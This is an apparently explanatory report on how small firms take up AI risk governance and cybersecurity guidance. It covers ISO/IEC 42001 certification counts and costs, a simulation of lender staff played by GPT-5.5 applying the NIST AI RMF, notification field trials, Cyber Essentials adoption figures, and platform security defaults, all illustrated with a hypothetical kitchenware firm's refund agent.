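Self-reports have other limits. Each firm decided for itself what "significant" meant, and the person in charge of technology answered for colleagues whose habits they may never have seen. Answering no is also awkward, especially in a government interview, so the 2% figure for firms that reported no checking is probably too low. Software logs would be a better measure. The kitchenware firm's agent could record how many refunds waited for approval, how long the email lead spent on each, and how many she rejected. If she approved 400 in a row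 at three seconds each, the firm would have very little human oversight in practice, even though a person had approved every refund.

### Reported breaches and reduced risk

None of these results measures reduced risk, the last of the four steps of reach. Comparing the problems at firms with and without good practices can give a misleading measure of it. In the cyber security data, larger businesses had far more policies, training and technical controls than smaller ones. Yet DSIT and the Home Office found that 69% of large businesses and 65% of medium ones had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 46% of small businesses and 42% of micro ones.

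Larger businesses attract more attacks and are better at noticing them. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that the low attack rates at small firms may partly reflect poorer identification and reporting. The same would apply to errors by AI agents. If the bookkeeper at the kitchenware firm begins matching refunds to orders each week, the number of known errors will rise even though the agent is no worse. A survey of AI incidents would then record more of them at this firm than at a competitor that never checks its refunds.

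### Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is still uncertain, although certificates should be easier to count than firms' internal practices because an outside body has to issue them. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

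ISO writes the ISO/IEC 42001 standard but does not inspect anyone. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and accreditation bodies, usually one per country, check that the certification bodies are competent. The system is still being built. The UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, its first certification body for the standard, in January 2026, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. In September 2026, a company called A Good Certification Group became one of only four bodies approved for the standard by the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

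The ISO Survey, the usual source for certificate totals, is an annual count that relies on certification bodies to report their numbers. Its 2024 edition covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. IAF CertSearch (2025), an international database of accredited certificates, provides the survey's past results and tracks certification activity daily. Searching it could in principle give a current total, though this would exclude certificates from unaccredited bodies.

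DNV, one of the larger certification bodies, has published its own count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Conte and Savini (2026), in slides for an Italian security conference, report that it had issued 46 worldwide by 23 June 2026, six of them in Italy. If 20 other bodies had each issued as many, the world total would be 966. Trade estimates for the first half of 2026 are in the low hundreds, which is plausible but hard to verify.

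Even the identity of the first certificate holder is unclear. According to Conte and Savini's slides, Cognizant, an IT services company, received the world's first certificate on 16 December 2024. But AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, dates its own to November 2024. Conte and Savini may mean the first certificate from DNV. There is no complete public list that would settle the question.

ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, had 96,709 certificates in the 2024 ISO Survey, according to an infographic by the certification company Global STD (2025). Even if ISO/IEC 42001 had 1,000 certificates, there would be nearly 100 security certificates for each AI one. The comparison is a little unfair because ISO/IEC 27001 has existed since 2005.

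The ISO Survey numbers are also inexact. The consultancy Mesopartner points out that totals are hard to compare over time because important certification bodies take part in some years and not in others. In the 2019 edition, some bodies from seven countries were missing, including the UK, the US and Japan. In earlier editions, some bodies had also confused certificates with sites, although one certificate may cover all of a company's 30 offices. ISO has asked for the two counts separately since 2018. The survey groups certificates by country and industry, so adding ISO/IEC 42001 would not show how many holders are small.

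### Sellers and users of AI

The best-known certificate holders sell AI. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Their reasons are largely commercial. Corporate customers are nervous about AI, and a seller can use a certificate to show them that an outside auditor has examined how it manages the risks. One audit can replace many customer questionnaires. The kitchenware firm has no comparable reason to pay for an audit, because its customers don't ask how it governs its refund agent.

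A seller's certificate can still affect a small firm, but less than the owner might assume. The 2024 AWS certificate covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which companies use to build applications on AI models. AWS passed its first follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings. Suppose the kitchenware firm's vendor built the refund agent on Bedrock. The auditors examined how AWS manages risk in running Bedrock, but not the vendor's agent or the instructions that the email lead typed into it. The owner could see the AWS certificate on the vendor's website and reasonably but wrongly conclude that somebody had checked her agent.

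Companies can also certify their own use of AI. Auditdata (2026), in Copenhagen, holds a certificate that covers AI in its consulting, its internal processes, and the development and operation of its products. The certificate does not authorise product labelling. Auditdata is a software developer with business customers, which makes it very different from a shop or a plumber, but its certificate shows that a deployer can bring its everyday use of AI within the standard's scope if it has a reason to.

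### What certification would cost the kitchenware firm

Certification bodies generally quote a price for each customer, so there is no standard fee. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, takes into account how many employees are involved in the AI life cycle and how complex the AI system is. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) adds the number of sites and uses of AI, the state of the firm's existing governance, and whether it already runs another ISO management system.

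The kitchenware firm's costs would be low on most of these, because it has one site, one agent and perhaps four people who work with it. But it has no existing management system to build on. A technology company that already holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification can reuse much of its paperwork, because the two standards share a structure, while the kitchenware firm would have to write its first internal audit plan.

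The certification work also lasts for years. KPMG describes an optional pre-audit, then a first stage in which auditors examine the firm's documents and a second in which they interview staff and check that the system operates as described. The firm corrects any problems they find before it receives its certificate, and yearly surveillance audits follow. Besides the auditors' fees, KPMG says a firm may pay for consultants, gap assessments and IT upgrades.

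Much of this time and expense doesn't shrink in proportion to the firm. A policy takes about as long to write for 12 people as for 60. At the kitchenware firm, the owner and the bookkeeper would have to put in the hours, and the owner would have to weigh the fees against what the agent saves, which may be part of one person's wages. KPMG, which sells these audits, says smaller companies can start with a scaled-down system that focuses on high-risk areas. CEPA is more doubtful and warns that even small AI vendors may struggle to afford consultants and auditors. Those vendors can at least hope the certificate will win them customers.

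ISMS.online sells software for managing compliance with ISO standards and would profit from encouraging certification, but it concedes that full certification may not be justified for a firm whose only AI is a third-party customer service chatbot with little customisation. The refund agent is riskier than such a chatbot because it can move money, but a spending limit and a weekly check would deal with much of that risk for a few hours' work. The firm could also buy the standard and follow the useful parts without hiring an auditor, in which case no certificate count would include it.

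### Why the NIST framework has no register

The certificate counts for ISO/IEC 42001 are poor, and there are none for the NIST AI RMF because it has no official certification. A firm can start or stop using the framework without telling NIST, and there is no event, such as an auditor's decision that the firm has met the requirements, for a register to record.

Download figures would be a poor measure of how many small firms use the framework, because one consultant might download it once and apply it at 50 small clients, and another 50 downloads might come from students writing essays. A private auditor could offer to assess a firm against the framework, but the result would depend on which subcategories the auditor chose and would not add the firm to any official list.

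Surveys are unreliable even about schemes that issue certificates. In the cyber security survey, 18% of businesses didn't know whether they adhered to ISO/IEC 27001 or to the UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, although the question went to the person most responsible for cyber security. Respondents must find it even harder to remember whether they follow a framework that issues no certificate. In Gradient Flow's survey, 40% of technical leaders reported education on the NIST AI RMF, compared with 30% of all respondents, so the framework's apparent spread depends partly on who at a company answers the survey.

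## Experiments with frameworks and with advice to small firms

Field trials in cyber security suggest that businesses often fix a fault once told about it, but mostly ignore general offers of help. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found that 57% of German website owners fixed a privacy fault after receiving a notice about it, compared with 9% of those who received none. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies behavioural science to public policy, helped offer a free security scan to more than 85,000 members of a small-business association, and fewer than 1% signed up. Neither trial involved AI, and there may not yet be a trial that gave small firms AI risk guidance and then measured what they did with their agents. The closest is an experiment with the NIST AI RMF in which a language model played all the staff.

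### A lender staffed by GPT-5.5

Simons and Broniatowski had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, play four people at a consumer lender: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager, and a "system owner", who represented the staff closest to the AI system.

In each prompt, one of the four dealt with either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant for underwriters, the people who decide on loans. That person also faced one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, or staff who had come to rely too much on the system. Every prompt included the framework and three questions: what the person would do, who had the authority to act, and how the action would affect risk. GPT-5.5 answered each of the 24 combinations five times, for a total of 120 responses.

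A language model then scored the 120 responses against fixed criteria. All of them got full marks for turning the framework into work that suited the role and for naming who was responsible for what. A middle manager might propose a monthly review of refused loans, for example. But the model counted such work as useful governance only if it helped the lender notice, decide or correct something. All 30 of the top executive's responses met that test, compared with 18 of 30 for the line executive, 6 of 30 for the middle manager and 3 of 30 for the system owner.

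Responses counted as useful governance about as often for the scoring model (27 of 60) as for the assistant (30 of 60). The scorer found a plausible reduction in risk much more often for the scoring model (17 of 60) than for the assistant (5 of 60). All 22 of the responses that plausibly reduced risk also counted as useful governance, as did 35 others.

One of Simons and Broniatowski's two diagnoses is that large organisations separate authority from knowledge. A system owner may be the first to see underwriters copying the assistant's reasoning into their files but can't pause the assistant, and the executive who can may never hear about the problem.

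The other is that the framework fits a bounded model better than a tool that is part of how people work. A scoring model produces numbers, so it is clear where to set a threshold or measure errors. An assistant can influence which facts an underwriter notices and how she justifies her decision, even if everything it writes is accurate. The scorer judged that the framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 responses, compared with 33 of 60 for the assistant. When the problem was overreliance on the assistant, the scorer judged the fit full in 16 of 20 responses, but the simulated staff offered no convincing way to reduce the risk in any of the 20.

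### What the simulation can support

The experiment relied on simulated staff, covered only one industry, and included no small firms. No human checked the scores. Simons and Broniatowski present the experiment as a way to develop theory.

The gap between executives and system owners is also partly a result of the scoring. To get full marks, a response had to connect the work to somebody who could change something, and high marks elsewhere could not make up for a missing connection. An executive already has that power, while a system owner has to report the fault to a manager and explain how the manager's decision would be passed back down, so equal scores were unlikely. The 30 and the 3 are therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap at a real lender. Running the same prompts another thousand times would make the figures more precise, but no more relevant to a real lender.

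Simons and Broniatowski argue that the simulation, if anything, favoured the framework, because GPT-5.5's characters knew unusually well who did what in their organisation. That is a good reason to take the failures seriously, but also a reason to doubt the perfect score for turning the framework into suitable work, since a real middle manager might not read past the first ten pages.

### Applying the two diagnoses to a firm of 12

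We can only infer what applies to the kitchenware firm. The first obstacle should be much smaller there, because the owner works near the two people who answer email, hears about odd refunds the same day, and can switch the agent off without asking anybody. But she can't repair it, whereas the vendor knows why the agent made a mistake and can change the model. Authority and knowledge are therefore still partly separated, now between the firm and its supplier.

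The second obstacle probably remains for part of the agent's work. Refunds, like loan scores, are easy to count and limit, but answering email is more like the underwriting assistant's work. If the agent handles every routine complaint, the email team may gradually get worse at telling which customers are taking advantage, and a £50 limit won't reveal that.

Time and expertise are also scarce in small firms. GPT-5.5 received the whole framework in its prompt and had no other work, while the owner would be reading it after a day's work. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of small-business decision-makers, points out that these businesses often have limited budgets and no dedicated IT security team. The simulation couldn't measure the effect of such shortages because its characters never ran out of time.

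Simons and Broniatowski try to explain why firms that know the framework don't adopt it, but this problem is poorly documented. They cite one study for it, Kolo's *From Framework to Practice* (2025), and don't quote any figures from it. The "RMF" in its subtitle, "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises", could mean either the AI framework or NIST's separate Risk Management Framework for security and privacy. Even if Kolo studied the AI framework, a mid-sized enterprise may have far more staff than a small operator. The citation is therefore weak support for any claim about small firms and AI guidance.

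### General advice and free offers

The Behavioural Insights Team ran its trial with the UK government and the Federation of Small Businesses. The Federation offered a free website scan in a weekly newsletter, using three messages. "What would happen if your website was attacked?" led 1.33% of recipients to click for more information, compared with 1.01% for a plain invitation to check the website's security and 0.69% for a metaphor about chinks in armour. The best message drew about three more clicks per thousand recipients than the plain one. The number of businesses that signed up did not differ significantly between messages.

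Many members presumably never opened the newsletter, so not all of the 99% considered the free scan and turned it down. But owners can miss guidance from NIST or a vendor in the same way, and reading a framework takes far more effort than accepting a scan.

In a second trial, the team sent alerts to 115 businesses that had signed up and had vulnerable websites. About half then patched at least one vulnerability. The trial compared the existing government alert with a version based on behavioural science. The existing one seemed to do slightly better, but the sample was too small to be sure. The team doesn't describe a group that received no alert, so some of these businesses might have patched anyway, perhaps through automatic updates. Even if the alerts caused all the patching, a newsletter to 85,000 members led fewer than 60 firms to patch a vulnerability.

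Better presentation may get more people to open a message without changing what they do. *Technical appendix* (2021), by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, describes a trial that randomly assigned 60,508 subscribers to one of six versions of a security email. Some versions had icons urging readers to act, and in the first half of the data these icons seemed to increase the share of people who opened the email. The researchers tracked opening, clicking and sharing, but not whether anybody's security improved. The recipients had asked for such emails, and many may not have run a business.

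The same researchers ran an experiment with small and medium-sized firms between August and October 2019, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Engaging small business in cyber safe practice*. In an online survey, the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government showed firms advice on phishing, software updates and backups as plain text, as infographics, or as a quiz with an infographic. After this and a similar experiment with individuals, the team concluded that "simply providing advice alone is insufficient to change behaviour". Surveys measure what people understand and intend better than what they do later, so they can't establish that conclusion by themselves, though it fits the poor response to the British newsletter.

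### Notices about a specific fault

The website owners in the German trial were in a similar position to a firm with a badly configured agent. Their sites used Google Analytics, a tool for studying visitors, without a setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. Google supplied the tool, but both Google and the German authorities held the website owner responsible for turning the setting on. Similarly, a small operator may be responsible for turning on a refund limit that its vendor leaves off by default.

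Maass and colleagues scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found the fault on 12.7% of them. They chose 4,594 owners, including companies and private individuals but no public bodies, and collected their contact details by hand. In July 2019 they sent notices to about 4,000 owners and kept the other 600 or so as a control group. They varied whether the notice came by letter or email, who sent it, and whether it described the fault as a privacy problem, a breach of data protection law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. They then scanned each website four times a day.

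The owners didn't know they were in an experiment, which makes the result easier to trust than one from volunteers who asked for a scan. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that people who realise they are being studied may behave differently.

| Notice | Owners who fixed the fault within about five weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| By email | 34% |
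| By letter | 44% |
| From university computer scientists | 39% |
| From a private individual | 40% |
| From university lawyers | 45% |
| Privacy problem only | 30% |
| Breach of the law | 43% |
| Breach of the law, with a possible fine | 50% |

The researchers sent a reminder a month after the first notice, and by the end of the second month the share of notified owners who had fixed the fault had risen from 41% to 57%. The figures in the table predate the reminders, so they are unaffected by a mistake in which every owner due a reminder letter from the lawyers got the wording about fines. The share who fixed the fault varied widely with the combination of message, sender and medium. By the end of the trial, it was 76% in the most successful group, who received letters from the lawyers, and 34% among those who received emails from the computer scientists about privacy.

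Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients considered whether the sender could plausibly cause them trouble. Earlier trials found little difference between senders, but none included lawyers writing about legal duties. German owners may also have been unusually nervous, because a competitor can send a business a formal warning and bill it for the cost. A notice that a firm had ignored the AI RMF would carry no such threat, since the framework is voluntary.

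In a survey after the trial, 59% of respondents said they had already heard of the setting, but only 13% had known that their website lacked it, and a fifth hadn't known that their website used Google Analytics at all. The respondents were probably more trusting than average, since they had agreed to answer another message from the same researchers. Still, the answers suggest that knowing about a safeguard doesn't help owners much if they assume it is already switched on.

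Of the owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether, a more drastic fix than Maass and colleagues expected. They counted it as a success, and it did protect visitors' privacy. A similar notice about an agent might lead some owners to switch the agent off, which would remove both the risk and the benefit.

The notices also led a supplier, WordPress.com, to correct the setting after one of the notified owners got in touch. Maass and colleagues had excluded 22 websites hosted by WordPress.com from the analysis because it controlled the setting centrally.

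The Behavioural Insights Team cites the trial as a reason to scan small firms' websites without waiting for them to sign up. It says 34% of website owners thanked the researchers, but that is 260 of the 764 who got in touch, and about 7% of everyone notified. Only 19 complained, so the case for unsolicited scans doesn't depend on the higher figure. A bigger difficulty is that an outsider usually can't see whether a firm's agent has a refund limit, whereas a website's code shows whether the privacy setting is on.

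### Settings last longer than habits

Seven months after the German trial ended, Maass and colleagues scanned the websites again. Of the 2,224 that had complied by the end of the trial, only 78 had the fault again, and another 38 were unreachable. The notices may also have had a delayed effect. Among websites that still had the fault when the trial ended, 24% of those whose owners had received a notice had been fixed seven months later, compared with 15% in the control group.

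Innovation Growth Lab's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs* describes a large field experiment in which employees of small and medium-sized firms received a phishing test, a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email. The test made them less vulnerable in the short term but not in the medium or long term. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the benefit could have faded gradually or suddenly.

The difference makes sense because a changed setting stays changed until somebody changes it back, whereas an employee has to recognise every new fraudulent email. At the kitchenware firm, the £50 limit is a setting, while the bookkeeper's weekly comparison of refunds with orders is a habit. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same pattern holds for agents. If it does, one good notice could be enough for the limit, but the weekly check would need regular reminders or software that does the matching.

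### Personal help

Evidence on personal help is thinner because none of these trials assigned it at random. Maass and colleagues answered questions from owners who contacted them, and 204 owners asked how to fix the fault or whether they had fixed it properly. A few offered their website login details so that the researchers could do the work. Owners who received help often fixed the fault, but those who ask for help are probably keener than average, so their success doesn't show how much the help contributed.

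The trial also included a free online tool that checked whether a website still had the fault. Nearly half of the notified owners used it, including 68% of those who complied. That comparison has the same weakness, since owners who intend to fix a fault have more reason to use the tool. An earlier experiment by Çetin and colleagues, which Maass and colleagues summarise, gave a similar tool to some recipients but not others and found no significant effect on how many fixed their systems.

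Many owners already had someone to ask for help. Among survey respondents who described how they had solved the problem, 38% did it without help, 31% passed it to an outside service provider, 13% gave it to a colleague, and 11% fixed it themselves after getting help. A notice to the kitchenware firm might go straight to its managed service provider, whose skill would then matter more than how well the owner understood the notice.

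Self-service tools can replace some of this expertise, though they seem to work best for firms that already have some. *Automating the Communication of Cybersecurity Knowledge* (Shojaifar, Fricker and Gwerder, 2020) studied small and medium-sized businesses using a tool that recommends improvements based on their answers to security questions, as a cheaper alternative to a consultant. The tool's success depended on the firm's practical skills, how well the tool suited the firm, and whether staff were willing to write down confidential information. The case studies had no comparison group, so they can't show whether a consultant would have achieved more.

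A researcher comparing written advice about agents with personal help would have to assign small firms to each at random. A vendor could run such a trial fairly cheaply because it can see its customers' settings. Among customers whose agents have no refund limit, it could send one group the NIST documents, send a second a short notice explaining how to set a limit, telephone a third, and leave the rest alone. Six months later, it could check its records to see which firms had set a limit and kept it, and how much their agents had refunded over that period.

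## What cybersecurity schemes show about small firms

Small firms have had voluntary guidance on cyber security for much longer than guidance on AI, and many follow it without having heard of it. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certificate for basic security, dates from 2014. DSIT and the Home Office found that in late 2025, 17% of UK businesses had heard of it and 5% said they held it, but 24% reported controls in all five areas it covers. External IT providers and software defaults probably explain much of the difference. They could also bring controls on AI agents to small firms, though mainly the controls that suit every firm.

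### The five controls

Cyber Essentials requires firewalls, which block unwanted connections from the internet, and secure configuration, such as replacing factory passwords. It also requires malware protection, prompt security updates, and limits on what each user's account can do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, owns the scheme, and the company IASME runs it through licensed certification bodies. For the standard certificate, a firm answers questions about its systems and an assessor checks the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems. Both certificates last 12 months.

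The kitchenware firm's managed service provider could do most of this work. It would turn on the firewall on every laptop, remove administrator rights from ordinary staff accounts and set updates to install automatically. It would do much the same for a dentist or an estate agent.

### More firms have the controls than know the scheme

At least 7% of businesses have all five Cyber Essentials controls without having heard of the scheme. That is more than a quarter of the businesses with the controls. This minimum assumes that every business that has heard of the scheme has the controls, so the real share must be higher, because many firms know the scheme and don't follow it. The pattern comes from smaller firms. Among medium businesses, slightly more have heard of the scheme (56%) than have the controls (51%).

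| | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Certificates issued in 2025, as a share of businesses | 1.3% | 6.7% | 21.8% | 48.0% |
| Sought outside information or guidance on cyber security | 41% | 58% | 71% | 61% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The certificate figures in the table come from *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which the security vendor CyberSmart compiled from government records. The other figures come from DSIT and the Home Office.

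The 24% reported by DSIT and the Home Office is the share of businesses that said yes to five questions, not the share that would pass an assessment. The questions covered firewalls (74% of businesses said yes), security controls on company devices (61%), restricted administrator rights (73%), malware protection (81%) and a policy of installing security updates within 14 days (34%). Because so few said yes to the updates question, it largely determines the result. It is also a poor measure of updating, because an owner with no policy would truthfully answer no even if the company's laptops were protected by automatic overnight updates. An owner could also say yes to "security controls" without knowing what they are.

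An assessor would ask for more than five answers. According to the security company DigitalXRAID, the scheme also changed in April 2026 how assessors treat two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) and added automatic fails for poor update management. If a third of the 24% would fail, practice would no longer exceed awareness for the full set of controls, though it still would for most individual controls.

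The awareness figures are probably too high as well. Interviewers read out the names of government initiatives, and 21% of micro businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice. That code had launched only a few months earlier, for companies that develop or sell software. It is hard to believe that more micro businesses know it than know Cyber Essentials, which is over ten years old. Some respondents presumably said yes because the name sounded familiar. A survey that read out "NIST AI Risk Management Framework" to shop owners would have the same problem.

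Some firms may have the controls because of Cyber Essentials without knowing it, since an IT company used the scheme's checklist to set up their laptops. Others may have bought laptops with the firewall already on.

### Advice and the people who pass it on

Official advice seems to explain only part of what small firms do. Only 13% of micro and small firms had heard of the NCSC's Small Business Guide. 58% of businesses recognised at least one item from the full list of government guidance and campaigns. Of those, 38% said they had changed something as a result and 46% said they had done nothing.

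Those answers can't be compared directly with the results of the free website scan, which fewer than 1% of the businesses offered it took up. The scan trial recorded sign-ups, while these owners were recalling why they had made a change. Taken at face value, their answers mean that government guidance led about 22% of all businesses to improve their security, but some of those businesses would have done so anyway.

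Among businesses aware of guidance, 10% had hired an outside security provider or outsourced the work, which was the most common change. Staff training and firewall changes came next, at 7% each. So even when official advice leads to a change, the owner may respond by having someone else deal with the problem.

Owners also tend to go to such companies first. When interviewers asked businesses where they got information, mostly without reading out a list of options, 24% of micro and 39% of small businesses mentioned an outside consultant or provider. Only 4% of all businesses mentioned any government source. In follow-up interviews, some smaller businesses said that official guidance seemed to be written for bigger ones. The owner of one micro business had asked their grandchildren for advice, but it was too technical to be much use.

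An outside provider often chooses a firm's controls as well as installing them. The chief executive of one small business told DSIT and the Home Office that its IT provider "has the final say in control". That would explain how a firm can have good security even if its owner has never heard of Cyber Essentials. How much providers improve security is less clear. Large businesses use them less than medium ones do but are more likely to have all five controls, presumably because they employ their own specialists.

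Advice and outside help can also work together. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes Kirbys Solicitors, a Yorkshire law firm with 10 to 49 staff. One of its directors first heard of the scheme in a free webinar run by the Law Society, the professional body he already belonged to. He then talked to the firm's outsourced IT specialist, who later helped the staff with the technical language, and the firm gained its certificate in 2021. This is a success story chosen for an evaluation, so it shows only that a small firm can reach certification this way.

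### Did large customers cause the rise in certificates?

The share of large businesses that require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials rose from 10% to 26% in a year, while the share of small businesses that said they held the certificate rose from 5% to 12%. The certificate records provide little evidence that large customers pushed their small suppliers into certifying.

First, most of the reported rise among small firms probably didn't happen. According to CyberSmart, small organisations received 12,535 certificates in 2024 and 14,832 in 2025, equivalent to 5.7% and then 6.7% of small businesses. If 12% of the UK's 220,000 or so small businesses held a certificate, there would be more than 26,000 certificates. The true share may be below 6.7%, since one organisation can hold several certificates. CyberSmart's compilation looks reliable, because its quarterly figures for the year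 to March 2025 add up to 37,300, close to the 37,298 given in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*.

Sampling error can't explain the whole difference. The survey included 507 small businesses, which gives the 12% figure a margin of error of about three percentage points, and even the low end of that range is well above 6.7%. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) called the survey clear and insightful but asked DSIT to state such margins more plainly. A more likely explanation is that interviewers asked whether a business "adhered" to Cyber Essentials, and a firm that follows the rules without a certificate could reasonably say yes.

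Respondents' answers about certification also often change between interviews. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities. Of those that said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, 39% no longer said so at the next interview. Some had moved to Cyber Essentials Plus or another standard, but probably not all of them.

The reasons organisations give when they apply are a better test of customers' influence. If large customers had caused the growth, a larger share of applicants should have said that a commercial contract required the certificate, but in CyberSmart's data that share fell slightly, from 12.8% in 2024 to 12.1% in 2025. About 8% of the growth in certificates came from that group, while 57% came from organisations that wanted "to give confidence to our Customers". Some of the latter may have been responding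 to a customer who had hinted at the certificate without writing it into a contract, so the contract figures may understate customers' influence.

Certification among small firms didn't speed up much either. Their certification rate had been rising by about 0.25 percentage points each quarter since mid-2024. It rose slightly faster in early 2026, which could be a delayed effect of customers' demands, and then returned to its earlier pace.

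Customer demands do lead some firms to certify. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of current and former certificate holders said that government contracts were the main reason they first certified. In the 2025 records, the figure is 12%, but those records include renewals, and a firm may renew for a different reason. The Cyber Resilience Pledge, a voluntary commitment that DSIT (2026) announced after the survey's interviews had ended, will be a stronger test of whether private customers' demands lead firms to certify. Signatories promise to require Cyber Essentials standards across their supply chains. If small firms' certification rate then rises faster than before, and more applicants cite commercial contracts, the evidence for customer pressure will be much stronger.

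### What insurers ask for

About half of businesses (47%) have some insurance against cyber risks. The share is 55% among small businesses and 61% among medium ones. Only 10% of businesses have a dedicated policy, and most of the other insured businesses have some cover within a broader one. Another 22% don't know whether they are insured, so an insurer probably hasn't asked them hard questions about their security recently.

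Insurers put pressure on some customers to get certified. An interviewee at a charity told DSIT and the Home Office that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. Another charity had never found the scheme very useful but was considering the Plus certificate because insurers increasingly asked for it. These are individual remarks from a few dozen interviews. An insurer's requirement was the stated reason for only 2% of certificates in 2025.

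A UK organisation with annual turnover under £20 million that certifies all of its operations can receive £25,000 of cyber cover with its certificate at no extra cost. In DSIT's evaluation, 55% of certificate holders had taken this cover. A link between insurance and certification therefore doesn't necessarily mean that insurers made organisations certify.

Insurers may also want different things from the scheme. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked the government to align Cyber Essentials with insurers' standards, beginning with backups. The minister replied in *Cybersecurity* (Narayan, 2026) that the government was encouraging "clear, proportionate conversations" with insurers and brokers.

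### When the platform changes the setting

Software companies can change far more settings than an advice campaign can, because they don't need each customer to act. For example, when Microsoft first offered two-factor login to all business customers of its Office software, fewer than 2% of monthly users had it on, according to Miller (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults", a group of basic settings that includes two-factor login, and began switching them on for new customers.

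Microsoft's existing customers stayed unprotected unless they turned the security features on themselves, and Microsoft found that many didn't know the features existed. In 2022 it began switching the defaults on for those who had never changed their security settings, often smaller organisations. Microsoft later reported that more than 94% left them on. By then, overall use of two-factor login had reached just over 37%, and the defaults accounted for more than half of that.

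The rise from 2% to 37% doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Some customers would have adopted two-factor login anyway as attacks became more common, and the two percentages may not cover the same users. But if the defaults accounted for more than half of the 37%, they added more than 18 percentage points, over nine times the original rate.

The 94% figure is also weak evidence that customers wanted two-factor login, because those who have never opened their security settings are unlikely to open them to turn something off. Whether they wanted it hardly affects how well it protects them. Microsoft recommends the defaults to organisations that want better security but "don't know how or where to start", which describes many small firms.

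A company can also make a control compulsory. GitHub, where developers store and share code, began requiring groups of contributors to use two-factor login in March 2023. Nearly 95% of those who received the requirement that year enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). Requests for help with two-factor login fell, which GitHub credits to heavy preparation. Software developers can handle a new login step more easily than most people, so a plumbing firm might need more help.

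A requirement doesn't guarantee immediate compliance either. *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation* (2020) notes that two-factor login was compulsory for staff at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, but only 75% had enrolled by the deadline. Enforcement would matter for agents as well. If a vendor refuses to run an agent until the customer sets a spending limit, every active customer will have a limit, which an email about a new policy would not achieve.

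People who accept a compulsory control don't necessarily become keener on security. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of two-factor login at a university, 40 of 57 participants said having to use it there hadn't motivated them to adopt it for other accounts. But 38 of the 57 already used it elsewhere, and some of them may have answered no because they needed no further motivation, which weakens the result as evidence of indifference.

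For other controls, the effect of a default or a requirement is harder to measure. Email authentication lets a receiving server check whether a message really comes from the address it displays. Adoption was slow when it was mostly voluntary. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that only about 5% of a million popular websites' domains had published a DMARC record, which tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail the check. Large mailbox providers now require these records from bulk senders, and repeating the scan would show how much the requirement increased adoption. Automatic updates probably protect many small firms already. One micro organisation told DSIT's evaluators that Windows would install an update if the staff didn't. But the UK survey's question about an update policy doesn't measure this protection.

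Defaults also depend on vendors building the control. An interviewee at a medium-sized retailer or wholesaler told DSIT and the Home Office that the firm's new customer database didn't support two-factor login. The interviewee had pointed this out beforehand, but the firm adopted the database anyway.

### Do certified firms suffer fewer incidents?

In technical assessments, the controls work well against common attacks. DSIT cites two assessments by Such and colleagues. In the first, from 2015, the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The second, from 2019, looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of those and partly with another 29%. The 2019 figures are a better guide to an ordinary firm, but both assessments show what the controls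 can do when a firm applies them properly, not whether the certificate makes a firm apply them.

Government statements rely more on insurance claims. The NCSC says organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance, a figure it got from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. In earlier data, from 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. The Record reported that a minister cited the 92% figure as evidence that the scheme "is working".

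Firms that choose to certify are probably more careful to begin with, and this could produce a large difference in claims even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 policies and careless firms make ten, with or without a certificate. If 95% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others, the certified firms will make 1.45 claims per 100 policies, 82% fewer than the 8.2 made by the others. Those are extreme assumptions, so it seems likely that the certificate or the controls contribute something, but we can't tell how much from the claims figures.

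Certificate holders' own answers suggest that selection is strong. DSIT asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place if they had never certified. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If that is right, certification did little to change the controls these firms had. But DSIT suspects that people overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and some interviewees said certification had exposed weaknesses they hadn't known about. Certification bodies also sent out most of the survey invitations, so people who were pleased with the scheme may have been more likely to respond.

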